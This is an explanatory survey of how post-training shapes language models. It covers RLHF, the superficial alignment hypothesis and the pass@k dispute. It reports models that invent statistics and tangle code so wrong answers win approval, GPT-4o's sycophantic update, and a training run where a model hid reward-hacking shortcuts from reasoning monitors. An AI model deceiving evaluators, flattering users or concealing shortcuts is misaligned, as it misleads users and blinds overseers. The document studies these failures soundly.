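The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after reward training, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. When asked what would happen if money went to open-access journals, the earlier version argued in general terms that publishers would have more to invest. The reward-trained version invented statistics, with named researchers and a gain of $16 billion a year for the American economy, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The reward-trained version also picked out sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After reward training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their reasoning mistakes were harder to see.

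The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests, even though the model had never seen the tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, while the earlier version of the model wrote a program for the same problem that passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

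In another problem, a ticket clerk starts with no money and has to give change to a queue of people. The earlier version's program looked at the two previous people in the queue without checking that there were two, and the evaluator spotted this at once. The reward-trained version's program included the check and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, but it was also wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that the model knew the right answer and hid it, as the word "mislead" suggests. The optimiser only had to reinforce whatever features won approval. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In earlier research, a similar probe had separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly in a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger. On the reward-trained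 model, the team's probe did little better than guessing. This model may have had no internal sign of deception to find, because it couldn't tell that its programs were wrong, or the probe may have measured the wrong thing.

### Training on true correctness

The team also trained both models with a reward for correct answers and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, so the models could improve at these tasks and the training method worked. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and people accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than after training on the imitated judgements.

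On the passages, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so the model got no reward for writing better arguments. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they weren't sure. On the programs, the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program was correct. The control therefore indicates that the problem comes mostly from the gap between the reward and correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

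### How far the result reaches

Both models were small even by 2024 standards. A stronger model might more easily raise its reward by answering correctly, but it might also write more convincing wrong answers. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger.

The judges also had only three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about fifteen. With more time, they would presumably have caught more of the invented evidence. However, the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and that setting produced the largest rise in accepted wrong answers. Giving raters more time during training therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward model will score persuasive wrong answers low.

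The programming result needs the most caution because the training used no human feedback. A reward for passing two easy tests doesn't penalize a model for failing the other 32, and evaluators who write easy tests will miss the same bugs. The simulated reward matched people's judgements well, so the setup is a fair model of careless review, but it is weaker evidence of how experienced programmers would judge code they had to maintain.

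Human feedback can also make answers more truthful, as it did for InstructGPT. Wen and colleagues chose tasks on which people struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones, and asked for a single verdict on each. More detailed feedback might be harder for a model to exploit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

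The update added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so such a reward can favour agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

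OpenAI's checks before release missed much the same problem as the reward did. A small group of users tried the update, and their clicks and preferences suggested they liked it. The automatic test results were generally good too, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

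Before the rollback, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and this removed much of the harmful effect. A tendency that new instructions can largely suppress overnight looks more like a default way of responding than a fixed goal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, may therefore have put it too strongly when he told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The old system prompt may have been part of the cause. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained the prompts from before and after the rollback and to have found differences that could explain the flattery.

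OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, or report whether the model's answers became less accurate. The case is therefore weaker evidence of the reward's effect than the controlled study is. But it shows that even a developer with far more data and staff than an academic team can mistake approval for improvement.

### Rewards that judge written reasoning

A reward can also go wrong when it depends on a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Developers read a model's written reasoning to check whether it took a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

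Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes a small training run in which the reward also depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model had largely stopped cheating. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

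If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 out of every 100 at the start to 46 out of a corresponding 126 at the end.

In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that rewarding the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them. Only one small run shows the effect, but the mechanism is the same as with the persuasive answers. In both cases, training changed the evidence the overseer relied on without improving the underlying behaviour.

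### Whether approval can connect words to the world

Some philosophers argue that human feedback can help give a model's words meaning, a more basic effect than making answers better or more popular.

A base model learns only which words go with which other words. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this kind of learning to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols and never to an actual horse or tree. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a neural network uses to represent words can be about things in the world, or whether only human readers give the output its meaning. They argue that some language models, particularly those trained with RLHF, can meet the requirements for being about things, but they do not claim that such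 models understand language.

Their argument rests on a theory of what makes an internal state, in a brain or a machine, represent something. The state must carry information about the thing through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. This isn't enough, because a representation must also be able to be wrong. So the state must have a function, which it can get from a history of selection or learning. For example, evolution kept some neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so one that fires when there is no edge is in error.

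Pretraining may provide part of the connection between a model's internal states and the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite experiments in which GPT-3, after some examples, could work out the numerical codes for colours it hadn't been shown, so the relations between its colour words roughly matched the relations between colours. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and a popular falsehood can be as good a prediction as the truth. Human feedback seems to add the rest of the connection. If people reward a sentence about Paris because it is true, training strengthens the states that produced it because of how they relate to the city.

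The reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment is a hard case for this argument. On this theory, a state's function depends on what training selected it for, and here training selected arguments that a model of human judges scored highly. The function of "Answer B is right" might then be to win agreement. A false answer that won agreement would have fulfilled that function, so it would not count as an error under the theory. The words might still be connected to the world, but to what an evaluator is likely to believe rather than to whether B is right.

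The theory allows a good reply, because selection never works on accuracy directly. Evolution kept edge-detecting neurons because animals that had them survived, but the neurons still have the function of detecting edges, because that is how they helped the animals survive. In the same way, if people approve of many answers because the answers are true, the states behind those answers can have the function of tracking the truth, even though some false answers win approval too. The theory requires that errors be possible, so a few rewarded errors don't refute it. Evaluators did respond to correctness in the programming task, where their judgements correlated with it at 0.49.

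The reply works only when accuracy explains why an answer was rewarded. That is plausible for InstructGPT, whose answers became much more truthful during reward training. It is much less plausible for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, because human approval of their answers rose while correctness hardly changed. If those models' words were connected to the world, the connection probably came mostly from pretraining or from the example answers.

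On this theory, a reward for correctness should connect a model's output to the facts better than a reward for approval does. But in the control experiment on passages, the reward depended only on whether the model chose the right option. Training could have given the choice of "B" the function of tracking what was in the passage, but the argument that followed had no effect on the reward.

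## Instruction following from a thousand examples or from a prompt

If human approval depends so much on how an answer looks, tuning may mostly change how answers look. This idea underlies the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, a small number of good examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

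Claims about a model's knowledge and claims about its abilities need separate evidence, though. A model could get all its knowledge from pretraining and still need a lot of tuning to reason reliably with that knowledge.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens, and used no reward training. They took 400 of the examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of benchmark tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all resembled those of a helpful assistant. For instance, the team threw out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person.

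Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with commercial models from April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. These figures include ties, and the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases.

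The commercial models were built on different base models, so a comparison with Alpaca 65B isolates the effect of tuning better. Alpaca 65B started from the same LLaMA model as LIMA and trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, yet the workers tended to prefer LIMA. In smaller experiments, the quality and variety of the examples mattered more than their number. A model tuned on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style scored half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale than one tuned on 2,000 unfiltered answers.

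These results show that a strong base model needs few examples to write answers people like. They are much weaker evidence about knowledge and ability, because the prompts were mostly open requests, such as planning a trip, and nobody checked the answers against an answer key. Team members also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, after much contact with the colleagues who wrote training examples.

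### A prompt in place of tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how often tuning changes a model's choice of the next token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model chose. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

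Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or began refusals. The two models mostly agreed on factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs. They differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

The percentages overstate how similar the models are, because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written. Suppose the two agree 77.7% of the time at each position, independently of the other positions. On its own, the base model would match the chat model's first ten tokens only about 8% of the time, and after the first difference it would be writing a different answer. A single token can also decide whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bill for pastries that comes to $694. The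 chat model chose 6 as the first digit of the total, but the base model would have chosen 8.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without any tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens in front of every request. The text describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample requests with answers. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary. In one sample, the user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant refuses but suggests better ways to deal with the theft. Yu and colleagues later used URIAL in their test of implicature.

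GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. These are the averages over all six:

| Base model | Base with a simple template | Base with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, a fixed prompt that contains a description of the assistant and example answers, two of the three base models scored higher than their tuned versions. Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 when the example answers were plain and the description was left out. Much of URIAL's benefit therefore came from the style of its answers and the description.

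This is good evidence that tuning elicits chat behaviour rather than creating it, since a thousand tokens is a small amount of help. It is less clear that the answers were as good in substance, because clarity and engagement are two of the six criteria and the prompt asks for exactly the kind of answer that scores well on them. Human judges agreed with the automatic comparisons 87.8% of the time, but they may like the same style. On mathematics and programming, the base models with URIAL were clearly behind OpenAI's models, and Lin and colleagues say that such tasks may still need tuning.

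### Ninety tuned models

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, looked for a similar relation on standard tests. They instruction-tuned 90 models, all versions of Llama 2 or Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The main comparison used 20,000 training examples from 37 datasets. They tested the base models with solved examples and the tuned models without them, then compared how the tasks ranked by difficulty for each group. The rankings correlated significantly. The team concluded that a tuned model, like its base, can only extrapolate from its pretraining data, with some added influence from the tuning data.

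The individual scores support this conclusion only in part. These are accuracies for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, in per cent, averaged over three tuning runs:

| Test | In the tuning data | Chance | Base, no examples | Base with examples | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | same task | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ | same task | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| QNLI | related tasks | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
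| StoryCloze | related tasks | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA | nothing similar | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | nothing similar | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking seven objects | nothing similar | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

When the tuning data contained nothing similar to the test, the tuned model did about as well as the base model did with examples in its prompt. Both models could answer SocialIQA's questions about everyday social situations but could not keep track of seven objects that change places.

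On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the base model by contrast stayed near chance even with examples, while the tuned model scored 80.7%. A correlation of rankings can't detect such a change. If tuning added 20 points to every score, the order of the tasks would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect.

The tuned model was trained on SNLI itself, so its score there may show only what direct training can do. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tuned models on data from which they had removed every task that, like SNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another. These models averaged 51.2% on MNLI, another such task. The base model scored 41.5%, even with MNLI examples in its prompt, and was behind in all three runs. Tuning on other comprehension tasks therefore helped more than prompting with examples of the task being tested. This shows that the base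 model's score with a few examples isn't a firm limit on what tuning can reach. It doesn't prove that tuning created an ability, because more or better examples might have closed the gap.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, many developers tried to catch up with ChatGPT by tuning open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by tuning LLaMA and GPT-2 models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

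On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia, the same training made the models worse. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test, and LLaMA's scores were as follows:

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had learned to match ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model with the most training did 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT contained a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as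 ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

The experiment supports the part of the hypothesis about knowledge. Training LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers gave it ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, while using a larger base model improved the factual scores. However, the result weakens LIMA's evidence, because crowd workers had also rated these much less accurate models as competitive with ChatGPT.

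The last row of the table needs another explanation. Six thousand questions can cover only a small part of Wikipedia, so the training probably helped the models retrieve facts they already had and state them briefly, though it may also have added a few. Gudibande and colleagues warn that imitating a better-informed model can do harm here, because a model trained on answers containing facts it doesn't know learns to guess.

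### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers to check whether a thousand examples are enough. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data for one skill at a time: school mathematics, programming, following precise instructions, or questions that take two steps to answer. The largest sets had between 2,700 and 15,000 examples. Scores followed a power law:

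score ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b is 10, ten times as many examples multiply the score by 10^(1/10), or about 1.26. Under this formula, the score keeps rising past a thousand examples, though the curve has to flatten before the score reaches 100%. The larger models also gained more from additional data.

The team then tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples of the skill they were testing. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, using the instructions that Zhou and colleagues had given their judges.

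| | Tuned on LIMA's examples | Tuned on 1,000 task examples |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics, GPT-4o's preference | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions, accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| Two-step questions, GPT-4o's preference | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, so such preferences can't show that LIMA's examples brought out everything the base model could do.

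The effect of the 1,000 mathematics examples is harder to determine. When GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type, formatting had improved very little after the first 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that tuning improves a model's reasoning, but they allow that it might instead teach the model to apply reasoning it already had, which would be elicitation. They tested only supervised tuning, so their results don't show how much reinforcement learning can add.

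Tuning can also add facts. The team collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3's training data end, and wrote two-step questions about them, such as who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. Training on the events raised the base model's accuracy from 12% to 37%. A version first trained in two-step reasoning on older facts improved from 27% to 55%, about the same gain. When the team instead put the relevant event in the prompt, the base model reached 34% and the version trained in reasoning reached 71%. The reasoning training had made the model much better at using a fact in its prompt, but hardly better at learning a new one through training.

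### Changing only the output layer

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest. In its last step, a language model multiplies its internal representation of the text, h, by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. The team froze everything else in the Llama 2 base models and trained an adjustment to this matrix, ΔW, so that

scores = (W + ΔW) × h

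gave probabilities as close as possible to those of the chat version. The adjusted model can prefer different words, but it arrives at h exactly as the base model does. Chen and colleagues call whatever this adjustment can capture superficial. These are the results in per cent:

| Test and model | Base | Adjusted output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
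| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |

On average, the adjustment recovered 58% of the chat version's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It recovered all of the gain in safety, with the adjusted models avoiding toxic answers and refusing harmful requests as well as the chat versions did. On the pastry bill, the adjusted model showed its working in the chat version's style and multiplied correctly, but it added the three amounts incorrectly and got $894. Chen and colleagues see such errors as a sign that the unrecovered part of the gain involves reasoning and combining information from the context.

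Training on LIMA's examples worked much less well than the adjustment, and it made the 7-billion-parameter model less safe. It raised the model's rate of unsafe answers from 0.66 to 0.84, while the URIAL prompt lowered it to 0.07. Only 13 of LIMA's examples involved harmful requests, so most of them trained the model to comply.

The experiment depends on treating a change as superficial if it is confined to the output layer. This boundary is somewhat arbitrary. The output layer has about 131 million weights in the smaller Llama 2, so a change confined to it can still be very large, and a much smaller change elsewhere, such as a better prompt, might achieve more.

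### Measuring the length of an adaptation

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces such boundaries with a single measure, the amount of information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score. The complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

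The superficial alignment hypothesis can be restated as the claim that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. For example, a program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems without a model would have to contain all the necessary information about English and arithmetic, but a few lines might be enough if the program could use a good model's weights.

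No method can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so the researchers wrote programs of several kinds and measured them. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples and first tuned the model on them, and others contained ready-made changes to the weights. The length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on the complexity, because the shortest such program can't be longer.

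The programs stored text compressed with the model itself. A token that the model gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space. The measured length also includes the Python script, but not standard software libraries.

With a minimal prompt, three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. In programs that used a prompt, the script took up 3,704 bits. The shortest programs were generally of this kind, and if this one was too, its prompt took up only about 650 bits. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference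 translation.

Higher scores required much longer programs. A program of about 151 kilobytes brought the larger Olmo 3 to 78.4% on GSM8K, only six points higher than a program about 1/275 as long. Even the longest programs did not do much better.

The researchers also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. With random weights, no program got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6% but took about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). The best score on IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as writing only in lower case, took about 3 megabytes. The best GSM8K score for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, 58.4%, took 6.2 gigabytes, roughly enough to store a new value for every weight in the model.

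After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) hardly improved the scores. SmolLM3 reached 82.8% on GSM8K, and its best score on IFEval rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. On this account, post-training shortens the program needed to reach the good performance that pretraining makes possible.

### How far this answers the critics

The new definition is consistent with the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found, because it makes complexity depend on the target score. A short program can get a model most of the way to a high score, but gaining the last few points takes a lot of information. The original hypothesis didn't specify a target score, so its supporters could cite the quick early gains while its critics cited the slow later ones.

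The researchers also repeated Chen and colleagues' output-layer method on Olmo 3, where it produced longer, less accurate programs than the best alternatives. The gap this method left in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the rest of tuning is deep, since other small changes can do more. Gudibande's result also fits, because a fact that isn't in the weights has to be in the program, and a program that gave LLaMA all of ChatGPT's knowledge would have to be enormous.

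In answering the critics, however, the researchers changed the hypothesis so that it no longer concerns format. A few hundred bits might make a model use numbered lists, or they might make it work through problems step by step and so get far more of them right. Both changes count as superficial if only the number of bits matters.

There is also no agreed length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, and the researchers report the whole trade-off between length and score instead of setting one. Readers who consider half a kilobyte superficial can point to the results for Olmo 3, while those who consider 6.2 gigabytes too long to be superficial can point to the results for SmolLM3.

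The figures are also only upper limits, so a program shorter than the 6.2 gigabytes given for SmolLM3 may exist. No program that was found brought the pretrained SmolLM3 close to the 82.8% it reached after post-training, although a program containing all the post-trained weights would reach it. Nobody knows whether a much shorter program could too. If one could, post-training mostly made an existing ability easier to reach; otherwise, it added a great deal.

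In the comparison before and after post-training, the tuned models had already practised the tasks, because the developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. The researchers acknowledge this and also ran the comparison on two other tasks. The pretrained checkpoints also appear to predate mid-training, which for SmolLM3 meant another 3.2 trillion tokens. Some of the improvement they attribute to post-training may therefore come from mid-training.

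Finally, a short program can be very hard to find. A 128-bit password fits in 16 bytes, but nobody could guess it. The researchers count the length of the finished program but not the data and computing used to produce it, which in some cases included a training set of 395,000 mathematics problems. A program of only a few bytes could therefore give a base model an ability that still counts as new, if nobody could feasibly have found that program without the training.

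## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and the pass@k dispute

Asking a base model the same question many times can also draw out a hidden ability. Mathematics suits this test because a program can check each final answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has also raised mathematics scores a great deal. According to Interconnects, RLVR on a few thousand problems can improve a model's mathematics more than training on millions of worked solutions. Interconnects considers this strong support for elicitation. However, the number of problems understates the amount of training, since the model writes many answers to each one.

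### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After reward training, the model solves A 95% of the time and never solves B.

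| Tries | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The trained model does three times as well as the base model on a single try, but the base model overtakes it at eight tries and usually solves both problems with 256 tries.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate

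pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible groups contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is about 53.3%. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula would give 48.8%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

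The pass@k estimate is noisiest when k equals n, the number of samples drawn per problem, because a single correct sample then makes a problem count as fully solved. For example, a problem that a model solves on average once in 256 tries has a 63% chance of counting as solved in a run of 256.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their reward-trained versions up to 1,024 tries at each problem. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other developers had made the reward-trained versions by applying RLVR directly to the base models, without instruction tuning. The six tests ranged from GSM8K, which has school problems, to AIME24, which has 30 problems from an American competition.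 The prompts contained no solved examples.

The trained models did better on one try, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. Even a trained model that started almost 30 points ahead on AIME24 eventually fell behind. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images, although the starting models in those tests had already gone through instruction tuning.

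They also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that its starting model had solved.

Another test used perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text:

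perplexity = exp(average of −log(probability of each token))

The trained model's solutions had about as low a perplexity under the base model as the more typical of the base model's own solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model. The perplexity comparison is weaker evidence than the lists of solved problems, because it covered only two problems and perplexity is an average over tokens, which can hide a decisive step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one token that the base model would generate only once in 1,000 times raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

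Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the group's average. The figures are percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on problems outside the training set:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
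|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled both one-try scores, with almost no loss at 256 tries. On MATH500, the trained model still scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 tries, as did the models trained with five other algorithms. The next 300 steps raised the one-try score on Omni-MATH by about 3 points but lowered the 256-try score by more than 4. So reward training doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and in this run most of the narrowing came late, when further training improved one-try scores only slightly.

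The ideal solution under a drift penalty would keep every answer the base model could give, so the losses must come from how real training works. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of these runs. When they added a small one, the model did much worse with 128 tries and about the same with one. Sampling more randomly from the trained model, to match the variety of the base model's answers, recovered only part of the loss.

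Their explanation is that attempts very different from the base model's usual output are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps returning to familiar approaches. Imitating a stronger model doesn't have this limit. When DeepSeek's developers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the trained model beat its base model at every number of tries.

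### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model may solve some problems at large k by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems if it had 1,024 tries at each problem.

Because of this risk, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME24, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, it did so for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge clearly. The trained model's figures were similar. Programming is also a useful check, since a program that passes all the tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

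In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated the same check and applied it to far more answers. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the formula for pass@k but counts an answer as correct only if the written reasoning is also accurate and complete. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each solution several times, and compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained with RLVR.

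On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up again. When the reasoning had to be correct as well as the answer, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 tries. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and another older set, and there was none on Minerva.

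This weakens the claim that base models can solve everything their trained versions can, but the measure may favour the trained model. A base model that skips an obvious step can fail the completeness requirement even if its method is right. The judge was also trained on a reasoning model's long solutions, so it may score solutions in that style higher.

Wen, Liu and colleagues also explain how a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Correct reasoning averages 0.64 more than this and faulty reasoning 0.16 less, so training makes correct reasoning more common. The training is imperfect because faulty reasoning still produces 8 of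 every 26 rewarded answers. In one run, the model eventually got almost all the easier training problems right, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained mistakes.

The argument depends on the model already reasoning correctly some of the time, so by itself it supports the view that reinforcement learning elicits reasoning the model already has. The speed of the change also supports this view, since reasoning on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within the first 20 training steps.

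### Longer training and the number of tries a user has

The team behind ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) suggested that earlier experiments had covered a single field and stopped before the model could explore. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues, the ProRL team saw new patterns of reasoning after longer training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Another team, which trained AceReason-Nemotron on mathematics and code, reported gains in pass@k at up to 1,024 tries. Pass@k fell in Yue's 450-step run, so longer training alone isn't enough, and the range of training problems may matter more. The dispute continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) took the opposite position to Yue and colleagues.

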